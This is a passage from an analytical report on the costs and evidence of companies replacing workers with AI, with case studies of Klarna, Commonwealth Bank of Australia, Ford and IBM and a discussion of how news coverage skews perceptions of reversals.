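Layoff counts can also understate AI's role, because a company can shrink without laying anyone off. For example, if 150 of a company's 1,000 employees quit or retire in a year, and the company gives 50 of their jobs to AI and hires people for the other 100, it ends the year with 50 fewer employees and no layoffs.

Many companies seem to prefer hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* cites research that describes a "big freeze" in hiring instead of mass layoffs, with a 14% drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find jobs. The fall in young people's employment in the American payroll data also fits that description.

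Leaving jobs unfilled is also cheaper than layoffs because the company pays no severance. The company in the earlier worked example would save $50,000 in the first year on each role left empty, instead of $35,000. The remaining employees may also be less frightened. Surveys of layoffs leave out this method, which is probably the least expensive way to replace workers, so their results will make replacement in general look worse than it is.

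In a survey of corporate executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026) found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Large companies' layoffs also get most of the news coverage, which can easily give readers an exaggerated idea of AI's effect on overall employment. The University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026) similarly concludes that the disruption is real in particular parts of the labour market but that people commonly overstate its scale.

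### What the data leave out

None of these datasets records a representative set of companies' full costs before and after they replaced workers. Each covers part of the net saving.

| Kind of data | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Pay, hours and the number of jobs | AI fees, oversight, lost customers |
| Company accounts | Total revenue and costs | Which changes the replacement caused |
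| Spending data | Payments to AI companies and freelancers | Employees' time, quality of the work |
| Share prices | What investors expect overall | What actually happened |
| Layoff counts | Jobs cut and the stated reason | Every cost and saving |

Linking several of these records would help. Agyekum has designed a study that would combine Canadian companies' accounts with payroll records and surveys of AI use. It would compare companies by the share of payroll they spent, before ChatGPT, on occupations whose tasks generative AI can do. A company's later success can't have influenced that share, so this should be fairer than comparing companies that chose to adopt AI with those that didn't.

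So far Agyekum has tested the method only on 20,000 invented companies, with an AI effect built into the data. The main test for whether the gains shrink as exposure rises detected this pattern in 93% of simulations. Once the real records replace the invented ones, researchers could also see which companies cut jobs and what happened to their revenue and total costs. They would still have to estimate oversight cost, because ordinary accounts don't separate pay for the hours employees spend checking AI output from the rest of their pay.

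## What happened at companies that replaced workers with AI

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Ford and IBM are not clear examples of companies that replaced workers with AI and then had to hire people again, although news reports have presented them that way. Klarna mainly cut its use of outside contractors, Commonwealth Bank withdrew its cuts within weeks, Ford may not have replaced anyone with AI, and IBM hired people for different jobs from the ones it had cut. IBM appears to have kept its cuts in place, and Klarna appears to have kept most of its cuts.

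### Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In early 2024, it launched a customer service assistant built with OpenAI. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it as highly as human agents, and it resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

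The agents whose work the assistant took over were employed by Klarna's outside customer service suppliers, as its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. With the assistant, Klarna needed a little over 2,000 of these agents instead of about 3,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for the suppliers and what it now expected to pay them, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. Klarna presumably owed the agents no severance. Siemiatkowski later said that the suppliers had moved the agents to other work, so nobody had lost a job, Customer Experience Dive (2026) reported, though he is unlikely to have known this about every agent.

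Klarna's own workforce was shrinking too, but mostly because the company stopped hiring in late 2023 and didn't replace people who left. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 two years later, according to Banking Dive. By early 2026 Klarna was attributing a larger fall, from 7,000 people to 3,000, to AI. The 7,000 must date from before the end of 2022, so the larger fall probably includes the roughly 800 people Klarna laid off that year. Siemiatkowski had told CBS News that those layoffs followed a change in investors' mood and had nothing to do with AI.

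#### The return to human agents

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). The company started recruiting human agents again, and many news outlets ran headlines calling the AI project a failure.

The change was smaller than those headlines suggested. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that it was still not replacing employees who left, with the sole exception of freelance customer service agents. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was by then doing the work of about 800 agents. The new recruits would handle complex conversations that Klarna had outsourced. In September he conceded that the company had "probably over indexed a little bit" on cutting costs (Reuters, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna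 taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025). At the time Klarna was advertising just over two dozen jobs.

*Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that by February 2026 Klarna was recruiting customers to work part-time from home as customer service agents. Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, compared the arrangement to driving for Uber. He expects human service to become a premium product, as handmade furniture did once factories made cheap furniture. He also expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030.

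#### Did Klarna lose money?

Klarna probably saved money on the assistant and then spent some of the savings on better service. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). He had once estimated that deploying it cost about $2 million to $3 million, according to HubSpot's *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished*. Even several times that cost would be well below the savings he reported.

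But those savings are hard to check. If the $60 million is the total since the launch, it is about $34 million a year, less than Klarna had forecast for 2024 alone. If it is an annual figure, it is about $70,000 per agent, more than Klarna's original estimate implied. The number of agents is also an estimate. In early 2024 Klarna equated 2.3 million conversations a month with 700 agents, but in May 2025 it equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with 800. That roughly halved the amount of work counted as one agent's, although an errand may take several conversations and the assistant was answering harder questions by then.

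Klarna's accounts leave it unclear how much its AI assistant saved. Fintech Takes found in the company's filing for its stock market listing that spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The $47 million fall in 2023 came before the assistant existed, so AI can't account for the whole decline. The $37 million fall in 2024 came mostly after its launch, but Klarna was already cutting these costs in other ways. On the other hand, Klarna's business was growing, so without the assistant its costs might have risen in 2024.

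Klarna's spending on customer service and operations has since started to rise again, from $51 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $58 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Klarna, 2026).

| Second quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Customer service and operations costs | +14% |
| Active customers | +8% |
| Value of purchases | +18% |
| Revenue | +27% |

These costs rose by about 5% per customer but fell by about 4% per dollar of purchases. Klarna's return to human agents may explain part of the rise, but the costs also cover other operations. At $58 million a quarter, Klarna would spend $232 million a year, more than in 2024 but less than in 2022, when its revenue was less than half as large.

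Klarna's overall profit is a poor measure of whether the assistant saved money, because loan losses, marketing and funding costs can all move profit by far more than the assistant saves. The company made a net profit of $9 million in the second quarter and lost $65 million in the third (Klarna, 2026). Headcount is also a poor measure of savings. In February, Klarna (2026) reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022, while operating expenses had fallen by only 8%. Revenue had more than doubled over the same period, so the company was doing much more business for slightly less money.

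### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI "voice bot" that answered calls, Information Age reported. These were half of a round of 90 cuts, according to Campbell's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025). The bank argued that automating simple queries made it easier and faster for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025).

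Commonwealth Bank said its AI bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But staff told their union that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes and took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

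Even if the bank's figure was right, it would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. Two thousand calls a week is about nine per working day for each of the 45 people. If an agent takes 40 calls a day, or 200 a week, the bot had done the work of about ten people. The bank would have needed another reason to cut the other 35 jobs, such as the bot also shortening the calls it passed on.

On 21 August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and apologised. A spokesperson said it had not "adequately consider[ed] all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The apology concerned only these 45 roles, so the rest of the 90 cuts may have gone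 ahead.

The bank corrected this planning error early, so it probably cost little. Most of the 45 had apparently not left yet, so the bank did not have to recruit and train replacements. Its main costs were probably overtime, managers' time and the tribunal case, and its reputation probably suffered somewhat. If the union had not intervened, the bank might have discovered the shortage only after the workers had left, when correcting it would have cost far more.

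### Ford

In June 2026, Ford said it had relied too heavily on AI for quality control and had spent three years hiring 350 veteran engineers to fix the resulting problems (Quartz, 2026). Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" (quoted in Anderson, *Ford Just Learned AI Isn't Better*).

Many reports called this rehiring. Rosenholtz wrote in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* that Ford had to rehire more than 300 engineers because AI couldn't match their experience. But Ford told Fortune (2026) only that it had "hired" more than 350 experienced specialists to work alongside newer staff. Kavermann wrote in *Ford moves to rehire veteran engineers after AI falls short on quality* that many were former Ford employees and others came from its suppliers. Ford's statement doesn't include the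 number of former employees, and "many" of 350 could mean 100 or 300.

It is also doubtful that AI had replaced any of them. Politis' *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short* describes systems that Ford introduced to replace human inspection, but Ford's statement doesn't mention layoffs. Galhotra's account is equally consistent with a company laying off its experts or letting them retire and trusting software to catch what they used to catch. Ford began hiring these engineers around the middle of 2023, only months after the release of ChatGPT, so the systems that had fallen short were probably an older kind of automation.

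Ford still uses AI for inspection, including two newer systems that assist factory workers rather than replace them. The systems help workers spot faults while a vehicle is still on the assembly line, according to MENA TECH. An engineering manager at one plant said many electrical problems had previously gone unnoticed until near the end of production.

The hiring may well have paid for itself. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, 350 of them cost $70 million a year, and Kavermann puts the cost of Ford's quality problems in the billions. Ford announced the hiring along with its first top ranking in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality since 2010. The engineers are an obvious explanation for the ranking, but Ford also changed its inspection tools over the same years. Ford's recalls are a poor test of either change because most of the record 94 that MENA TECH reported in a single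 year involved vehicles built before 2023.

### IBM

In May 2025, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI had taken over the work of several hundred HR employees (HR Grapevine, 2025). IBM's total employment had still risen, because the company used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople, according to Entrepreneur's *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*.

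Most of the HR work went to AskHR, an AI agent that answers employees' questions and carries out simple requests, such as booking holiday or producing a letter confirming employment. IBM said it had automated 94% of routine HR requests, according to SHRM, the American association for HR professionals. That figure covers only routine requests. HR departments also deal with disputes, dismissals and illness, and a single difficult case can take longer than hundreds of questions about payslips.

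IBM's HR operating costs fell by 40% over four years, according to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*. This is the best evidence from any of the four companies that replacing staff reduced costs, but IBM has an interest in the result because it sells AI systems like AskHR to other companies. IBM says only that AskHR "helped contribute" to the fall, so other changes must have contributed too. It is also unclear whether the 40% includes the cost of developing AskHR. For example, if the HR department's costs fell from $100 million to $60 million a year, but IBM's technology department spent $15 million a year on AskHR, the company would really save $25 million a year.

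IBM also reports productivity gains of $3.5 billion over two years across 70 business units. A company can calculate such gains by assigning a dollar value to the hours its employees save, so the $3.5 billion may not be money that IBM kept.

IBM began testing assistants for payroll questions nearly a decade before AskHR came into wide use, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. In 2023 Krishna said that IBM would slow or pause hiring for jobs that AI could do, so some of the several hundred roles may have disappeared as people left. IBM has not said when the reductions took place. It also admits that its move to AI in HR "wasn't linear".

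### Why the outcomes differed

| Company | Work the AI took over | Work left to people | Testing before the cuts | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Two-thirds of customer service chats | Complex conversations, and customers who want a person | One month of full use before the announcement, after an earlier tool that assisted agents | $60 million saved; $2–3 million to deploy |
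| Commonwealth Bank | Simple phone queries | All other calls, which staff said were increasing | The bot was in use, but the bank misjudged its effect | A disputed fall of 2,000 calls a week |
| Ford | Some quality checks | Finding design and production faults that need experience to recognise | Unclear | 350 specialists hired |
| IBM | 94% of routine HR requests | Everything that isn't routine | Nearly a decade of trials | HR operating costs down 40% in four years |

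At Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and IBM, AI took over the simple requests, which are common but quick to answer. A manager who counts requests will therefore overestimate how many workers AI can replace. Suppose a service team gets 900 requests a day: 600 simple ones that take 5 minutes each and 300 difficult ones that take 20. The simple requests take 3,000 minutes in total and the difficult ones 6,000, so an AI system that answers all the simple ones handles two-thirds of the requests but only one-third of the work.

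Klarna's figures show such a gap. Its assistant handled two-thirds of chats, but Klarna needed only about 23% fewer agents (700 out of 3,000). Some of the gap is probably because agents also answer phone calls and emails. Even so, a company that had cut two-thirds of its agents because of the chat figure would have been badly short of staff.

How each company cut its workforce also affected how much a mistake could cost. Klarna bought less from suppliers and didn't replace employees who left, so it could add freelancers later without having paid severance first. IBM moved its spending to other kinds of work. Commonwealth Bank chose compulsory redundancies, which are the most expensive to reverse once people have left, and based them on an estimate that its own staff could see was wrong. The bank had its bot in operation before it announced the cuts, but testing helps only if managers measure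 the right thing, and they would not have learned from a fall in simple calls how much work remained.

None of the four companies has published the full cost of replacing workers with AI. Klarna comes closest, having published a saving, a deployment cost and its total service spending. A full calculation would also need the freelancers' pay, the time staff spend overseeing the assistant and the profit lost from any customers who left because of poor service. Siemiatkowski admitted that quality had suffered, but Klarna has not given a figure for what that cost, which could be anything from almost nothing to more than any of the other costs.

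### Why reversals make news

A journalist can only report a reversal if the company announced the original decision. Klarna made its claim about 700 agents in a press release, and Siemiatkowski had said that AI could already do every job people do, so it was an obvious story when Klarna started recruiting agents again. A company that had never mentioned its AI system could have hired the same number of agents without outsiders noticing.

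A failure is also more likely to become public if someone wants it known. At Commonwealth Bank, the union had members in the call centre who knew what was happening, a tribunal case to win and good reason to publicise the result. Most offices have no such union. If an AI replacement fails there, the company can advertise the job again under a new title, and outsiders would see an ordinary vacancy.

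Companies that succeed often have reasons to keep quiet too. Siemiatkowski said people were angry when Klarna announced what its assistant could do, and other executives will have noticed. A company that saves money by leaving jobs empty can report higher profits without mentioning AI. The successes that become public tend to come from companies that stand to benefit from the attention, such as IBM, which sells AI, and Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares. Their savings may be real, but they are probably larger than those of a typical company that tried the same thing.

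Reporters can also misreport a success as a failure. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* claimed that IBM had laid off about 8,000 people, mostly in HR, and then "quietly" rehired to fill the gaps. Krishna had spoken of several hundred HR jobs. The larger number probably comes from an IBM executive's earlier forecast that AI could replace 7,800 jobs, which Entrepreneur had also reported. According to the People Matters article itself, the new jobs were in areas far removed from HR, so IBM was expanding elsewhere, not filling gaps left by AI.

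News coverage can make failures look more common than they are if journalists report them more often than successes. Suppose 100 companies replace workers with AI, and 30 lose money while 70 save it. If journalists report one in three of the failures and one in 35 of the successes, readers will see ten stories about failures and two about successes, although most of the companies saved money. Nobody knows the real rates of coverage, so a long list of companies that changed their minds can't show how common such reversals are.
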